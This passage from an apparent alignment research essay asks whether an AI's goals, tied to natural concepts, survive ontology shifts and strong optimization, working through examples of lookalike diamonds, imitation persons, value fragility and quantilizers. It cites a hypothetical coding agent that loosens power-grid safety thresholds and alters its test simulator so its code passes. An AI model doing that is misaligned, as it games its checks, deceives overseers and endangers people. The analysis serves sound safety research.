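| Bad goals get the same protection as good ones | Harmful and helpful goals in equally natural concepts survive equally well |

The first two rows would be hard to tell apart by testing a single goal, since both allow some change. Researchers would need to test several goals and predict in advance which concepts the new theory would leave intact. If the changes were mostly in goals whose concepts the two theories treat differently, that would favour the view that natural concepts protect goals. If goals about diamonds changed just as much, that would count against the view, even if the model could still identify diamonds perfectly.

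A third copy of the model could keep receiving rewards for choosing diamonds while it learned the new theory, as Turner's robot does. If this copy kept its goal but the unrewarded copy did not, developers could preserve a goal only by continuing to train the model on it, and only while they could still tell which outcomes to reward.

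## Whether a surviving concept can withstand strong optimization

A concept can survive every change in an agent's world model, with the goal still attached to it, and yet fail when the agent acts on it. The agent learned the concept from cases it happened to encounter. When it pursues the goal, it searches for the cases that score highest, and the concept may be inaccurate for those cases.

### Average error and error under selection

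A concept's average error is how often it misclassifies things from an ordinary mix, such as the stones in jewellers' shops. Its error under selection is how often it misclassifies things an agent chooses because they score well. The natural latent theorems limit the average error in translation.

This example is invented. An agent's concept of diamond is correct except that it counts one lookalike material as diamond. The lookalike makes up 1% of ordinary samples, so the concept's average error is 1%. Making a kilogram of real diamond takes 10 units of resources, and making a kilogram of the lookalike takes 1. The agent has 1,000 units and wants as many kilograms of "diamond" as possible, so it makes 1,000 kg of the lookalike instead of 100 kg of real diamond. The concept is wrong about everything the agent makes, so its error under selection is 100%.

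The result would be the same if the lookalike made up one sample in a billion instead of 1%, provided the agent found it. The lookalike also doesn't have to count fully as diamond. If a kilogram of it counts as a fifth of a kilogram of diamond, it still scores 200 to diamond's 100. The agent's doubts protect the goal only if they push that fraction below a tenth, the ratio of the lookalike's price to diamond's.

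The lookalike's rarity protects the goal from an agent that doesn't search much. If the agent looks at ten ordinary samples and copies the cheapest one it accepts, it has about a 10% chance of finding the lookalike. With 500 samples, the chance is over 99%.

For diamonds, a concept that is too narrow does much less harm than one that is too wide. One commenter imagined an agent that recognizes only diamonds of the usual shape. It would never build a planet of pure carbon crystal, but it would still make a great many diamonds. A narrow concept isn't safer for persons, because an agent has no reason to look after people whom its concept of a person leaves out.

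The same commenter hoped that developers could train concepts to resist this kind of failure, as researchers have tried to do with image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can make an ordinary classifier mistake a dog for a cat. He recalled a more robust classifier that changed its answer only when the altered picture looked like the other animal. That is encouraging, but an agent that can invent new materials has many more ways to find a concept's mistakes than someone adjusting pixels has to find a classifier's.

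### How much damage a small disagreement can do

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with even less room for error. An agent controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People rate the setting that sends both trains straight on at 0.9, the two settings that turn one train at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that turns both trains and makes them crash at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. Twenty switches would have about a million settings, so a test of randomly chosen ones would almost never include the fatal one.

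Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, only complete agreement rules out such a goal. Less agreement is needed when some outcomes are perfect, because both sides use a scale that stops at 1, so the agent cannot rate a crash above a perfect outcome that it rates correctly. To be certain to choose the worst outcome, the agent must underrate every perfect one. If 100,000 of the million settings were perfect, it would have to be wrong about all the perfect ones and the crash, or at least 100,001 settings. With fewer mistakes, it might rate a crash and a perfect outcome equally, and its choice would depend on how it broke the tie.

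Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously. However strict the test is, some catastrophic goal passes it. They construct one by adding a very thin spike to people's own values at the worst possible state. This proves that such goals exist but not that training is likely to produce them, and they concede that the spike is unnatural.

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that trained systems will learn compact concepts, which is a further reason not to expect such spikes. But the problem of the lookalike diamond doesn't depend on a spike, because "hard, clear and sparkling" is a simple concept that fits the lookalike as well as it fits a real diamond. Naturalness therefore protects a goal much better against spikes than against lookalikes.

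*Formalizing the fragility of values* makes the optimistic point that small changes in values usually have small effects, but it also notes that adding a minus sign is a tiny change with the worst possible effect. Whether a small change has a small effect depends largely on how one measures the change. Suppose the agent's score for every outcome is within ε of the true score. The agent may then overrate its own choice by up to ε and underrate the best choice by up to ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. Such a guarantee would largely solve the problem.

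In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), an informal account of the work on fragility, Cross doubts that anyone could provide the guarantee, because one local mistake anywhere would break it. Ordinary training does not provide it. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that approximation, limited data and imperfect optimization always leave a trained model somewhat short of its intended objective, however well people specify it.

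### Outer appearance and inner structure

One critic argued that, under Wentworth's theory, imitations could fit natural abstractions. If a natural abstraction keeps only the information that matters far away, the concept of a nail would include its shape, colour and weight but not the iron, since another mixture of metals could have the same colour and weight. Similarly, an agent's concept of diamond would include hardness, shine and density but not the carbon atoms that produce them.

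The critic imagined a case in which everything else goes well. Developers reward the agent for acquiring diamonds, look inside it, and confirm that it values its own concept of diamond. Once the agent is free to act, it finds a hard, shiny, dense material that is easier to make than diamond, and makes that instead.

A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the same mechanism more generally. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the agent's goal includes only some of them. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes. An agent whose goal omits inner structure has the same reason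 to reduce it.

Wentworth replied that a natural abstraction can include what is inside a thing. The typical DNA sequence of a tree species is hidden in the trees' cells, but trees many miles apart have nearly the same sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors, so the inside of one tree is informative about the inside of another. Even a single strand of DNA keeps its sequence over a long time. Biologists had a concept of the sequence well before they could read all of it, so people can have a concept of something they have not observed.

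This reply works well for diamonds. They have no ancestors, but the same arrangement of carbon atoms repeats throughout each crystal, so anyone who examines one fragment learns the structure of the rest. An agent with X-ray equipment would very probably form a concept of that arrangement.

That makes the right concept available, but the agent's rewards may have attached its goal to shininess instead. Turner's plan to penalize his robot for approaching shiny substitutes addresses this only for the substitutes that trainers think of.

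Another commenter answered that a material that behaves exactly like diamond is diamond for all practical purposes, whatever is inside it. This is reasonable for a perfect substitute, but the critic's agent only needs a material that matches the properties in its concept of diamond. A stone could be as hard, shiny and dense as diamond but conduct heat too poorly to be useful for cooling electronics.

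### Imitation persons

The same argument applies to persons, with more serious consequences. Suppose an agent wants persons to be happy and recognizes them by how they look, talk and respond. The easiest way to achieve its goal could be to run simple programs that pass for happy people but have no experiences.

Worrying about this does not require believing in zombies, although the commenter who accepted imitation diamonds thought it did. In philosophy, a zombie is physically identical to a person, inside and out, but has no experiences. The imitation is different inside, which is why it takes fewer resources to make. Someone can think that zombies are impossible and still doubt that a much simpler program feels anything.

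People also care about inner states that don't show. In rare cases a patient wakes during surgery while a drug keeps her paralysed, and nobody can see that she is in pain. A defender of the commenter could say that a brain scan would reveal her pain, but once scans count as evidence, outward behaviour is no longer the whole test, and a close enough examination of the imitation would reveal a difference too. A scan can't settle whether that difference matters, because there is no agreed theory of which inner processes produce experience.

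Wentworth's reply about DNA helps only partly here. People inherit their genes and the basic layout of their brains from common ancestors, so the inner structure of persons is probably about as natural as that of trees, and an agent that studied people closely would learn it. But everyone the agent studied had both human inner structure and human behaviour. Its imitations would be the first things to have the behaviour without the structure, so nothing it learned from people determines whether they count as persons. If the agent requires the full structure, it may exclude a mind that runs on a computer, even if that mind can suffer. Otherwise, it has to decide which parts of the structure are essential.

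The critic saw two ways the problem might be avoided. Wentworth's theory might be wrong about how minds form concepts, since people do seem to care about inner structure. Or someone might design an agent whose goals are explicitly about which computations are running, though the critic conceded that nobody knows how to build one.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* contains a similar story, in which an AI replaces people with something easier to make. Wentworth expects this to happen as soon as the AI optimizes hard enough to break the translation of human concepts into its ontology. The lookalike diamond suggests that this could happen even with an excellent translation, if it has a single exception that is easy to make.

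A reader of that post asked whether two people would be equally dangerous to each other, given a large enough difference in power, since no two people have quite the same concepts. Another replied that human brains share an architecture, so their concepts differ much less. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how small the difference has to be to be safe. The amount of disagreement may matter less than whether the concepts disagree about any outcome that is easy to bring about.

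### Errors in good goals and errors in bad ones

The same error has very different consequences for people depending on the agent's goal. The table compares an agent that has an accurate concept of a person with one whose concept also includes imitations that are easy to make. It assumes that the imitations feel nothing.

| What the agent wants | Result with an accurate concept | Result with a concept that accepts imitations |
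|---|---|---|
| Happy people | Good for people | Imitation people, and nothing that people value |
| Paperclips | No benefit to people | Odd paperclips, and still no benefit to people |
| Miserable people | Terrible for people | Imitation victims, and perhaps less real suffering |

An error in a goal about human welfare can therefore destroy everything people hoped to get from it, while the same error in a paperclip goal produces wires that don't hold paper. In both cases, the agent succeeds by its own standard. Even if good and bad goals survive refinement equally well, strong optimization adds a further risk to the good ones. In the earlier survival model, the survival of a good goal would no longer guarantee a good outcome.

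The last row is an exception, since an error in a malicious goal could help people. An agent that wanted human suffering might find it easier to torment programs that cry out but feel nothing. But it might still kill real people to get their resources.

Paperclip concepts do not necessarily withstand optimization better than concepts of welfare. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization, and this definition applies to any two agents. Someone who truly wanted paperclips would be as disappointed by the odd paperclips as people would be by the imitation persons. People find one result worse than the other because they care about only one of these goals.

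### Goals that are partly good

The damage is greatest when an agent has a single target and values every extra unit of it equally. Suppose the agent values real diamond and the lookalike separately, as Soares thought an agent trained on diamonds might value several related things. If it adds up the kilograms of both, it will still use all 1,000 units on the lookalike.

If each kind has diminishing returns, so that the agent's score is the square root of the kilograms of diamond plus the square root of the kilograms of lookalike, the best plan spends about 91 units on real diamond and the rest on the lookalike, producing 9 kg of diamond and 909 kg of lookalike. People get only 9% of the diamond they could have had, but that is much better than none. If the goal concerned persons instead of diamonds and the agent had a whole galaxy of resources, 9% could be an enormous amount of good.

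However, diminishing returns help only if the agent can tell the two apart. An agent with one concept that covers both would still fill its quota with the kind that is easier to produce.

A goal can also be partly good because it includes everything people care about but in the wrong proportions. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, where better ingredients mean fewer meals. They prove that for every efficient combination of the two, some goal that increases with both is highest there. One such goal leads the agent to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

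If human values are a particular balance among natural things, an agent could recognize health, friendship and freedom perfectly and still sacrifice one of them because it traded them off at the wrong rates. The potential harm depends on the worst efficient combination of these goods, where a combination is efficient if no good can be increased without reducing another. If people could live well under every efficient combination, they could live with any agent of this kind.

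Carlsmith adds that constantly imagining AIs with goals as alien as paperclips makes values look more fragile than they may be. An AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest, but had slightly wrong concepts of all three, might behave much like one with the right concepts for a long time. He thinks their behavior would diverge only under some amount of extreme optimization, but how much is an open question.

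### Agents that do not maximize

An agent that doesn't look for the very best option is less likely to choose one where its concepts are wrong. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of its options. Cross and colleagues suggest it as a possible alternative to maximizers.

In the diamond example, suppose 99% of ordinary plans make real diamond and 1% make the lookalike, and that all the lookalike plans score near the top. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of plans then has a one-in-ten chance of making the lookalike, whereas a maximizer is certain to make it. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes any kind of plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. The error under selection is therefore at most the average error divided by q, so a low average error is a real safeguard for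 an agent limited in this way.

With this safeguard, nine times out of ten the agent makes only the 100 kg of diamond that an ordinary plan would have produced. The risk also grows with repetition. Over ten independent decisions, the chance of choosing the lookalike at least once is about 65%. The limit depends on what counts as an ordinary plan, which could change when a better world model gives the agent new options.

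Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents with a fixed goal about outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. An incompetent agent could not have done this much harm. Designers can forbid each trick they know about, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

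Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information a safe goal must contain. Roughly, it is the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must identify before the agent can expect to attain one. If identifying a safe outcome takes 10 bits and only one outcome in a million is attainable, the goal needs about 10 million bits, but it needs only about 20 if half of all outcomes are attainable.

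The theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. Natural concepts ought to help because they group many outcomes together. A second theorem allows for groups of equally good outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues expect the groups to be about as hard to attain as single outcomes. If natural concepts divide the possibilities into a few broad groups that are easy to attain, the minimum could be small. The agent's groups would still have to match people's at their boundaries, where the lookalikes are.

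Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited amount of optimization can be better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent pursues its goal but incurs a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline. As long as some of the baseline policies are better than others, the agent can do better on average than the baseline with a goal that contains very little information, if it optimizes at a suitable strength. The theorem doesn't identify that strength, so designers would have to find it themselves.

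Limits on optimization would also reduce the harm from bad goals. A paperclip agent that was content with a million paperclips would leave most of the world alone. Unlike stable concepts, such limits are useful even if training produced the wrong goal, provided the agent keeps them as it becomes more capable.

People can also keep revising the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can produce steady improvement if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. With diamonds, someone could test the first batch, discover the lookalike and correct the goal before the agent had used much of its budget. A first batch of imitation persons would be much harder to catch, because they would say they were happy if asked.
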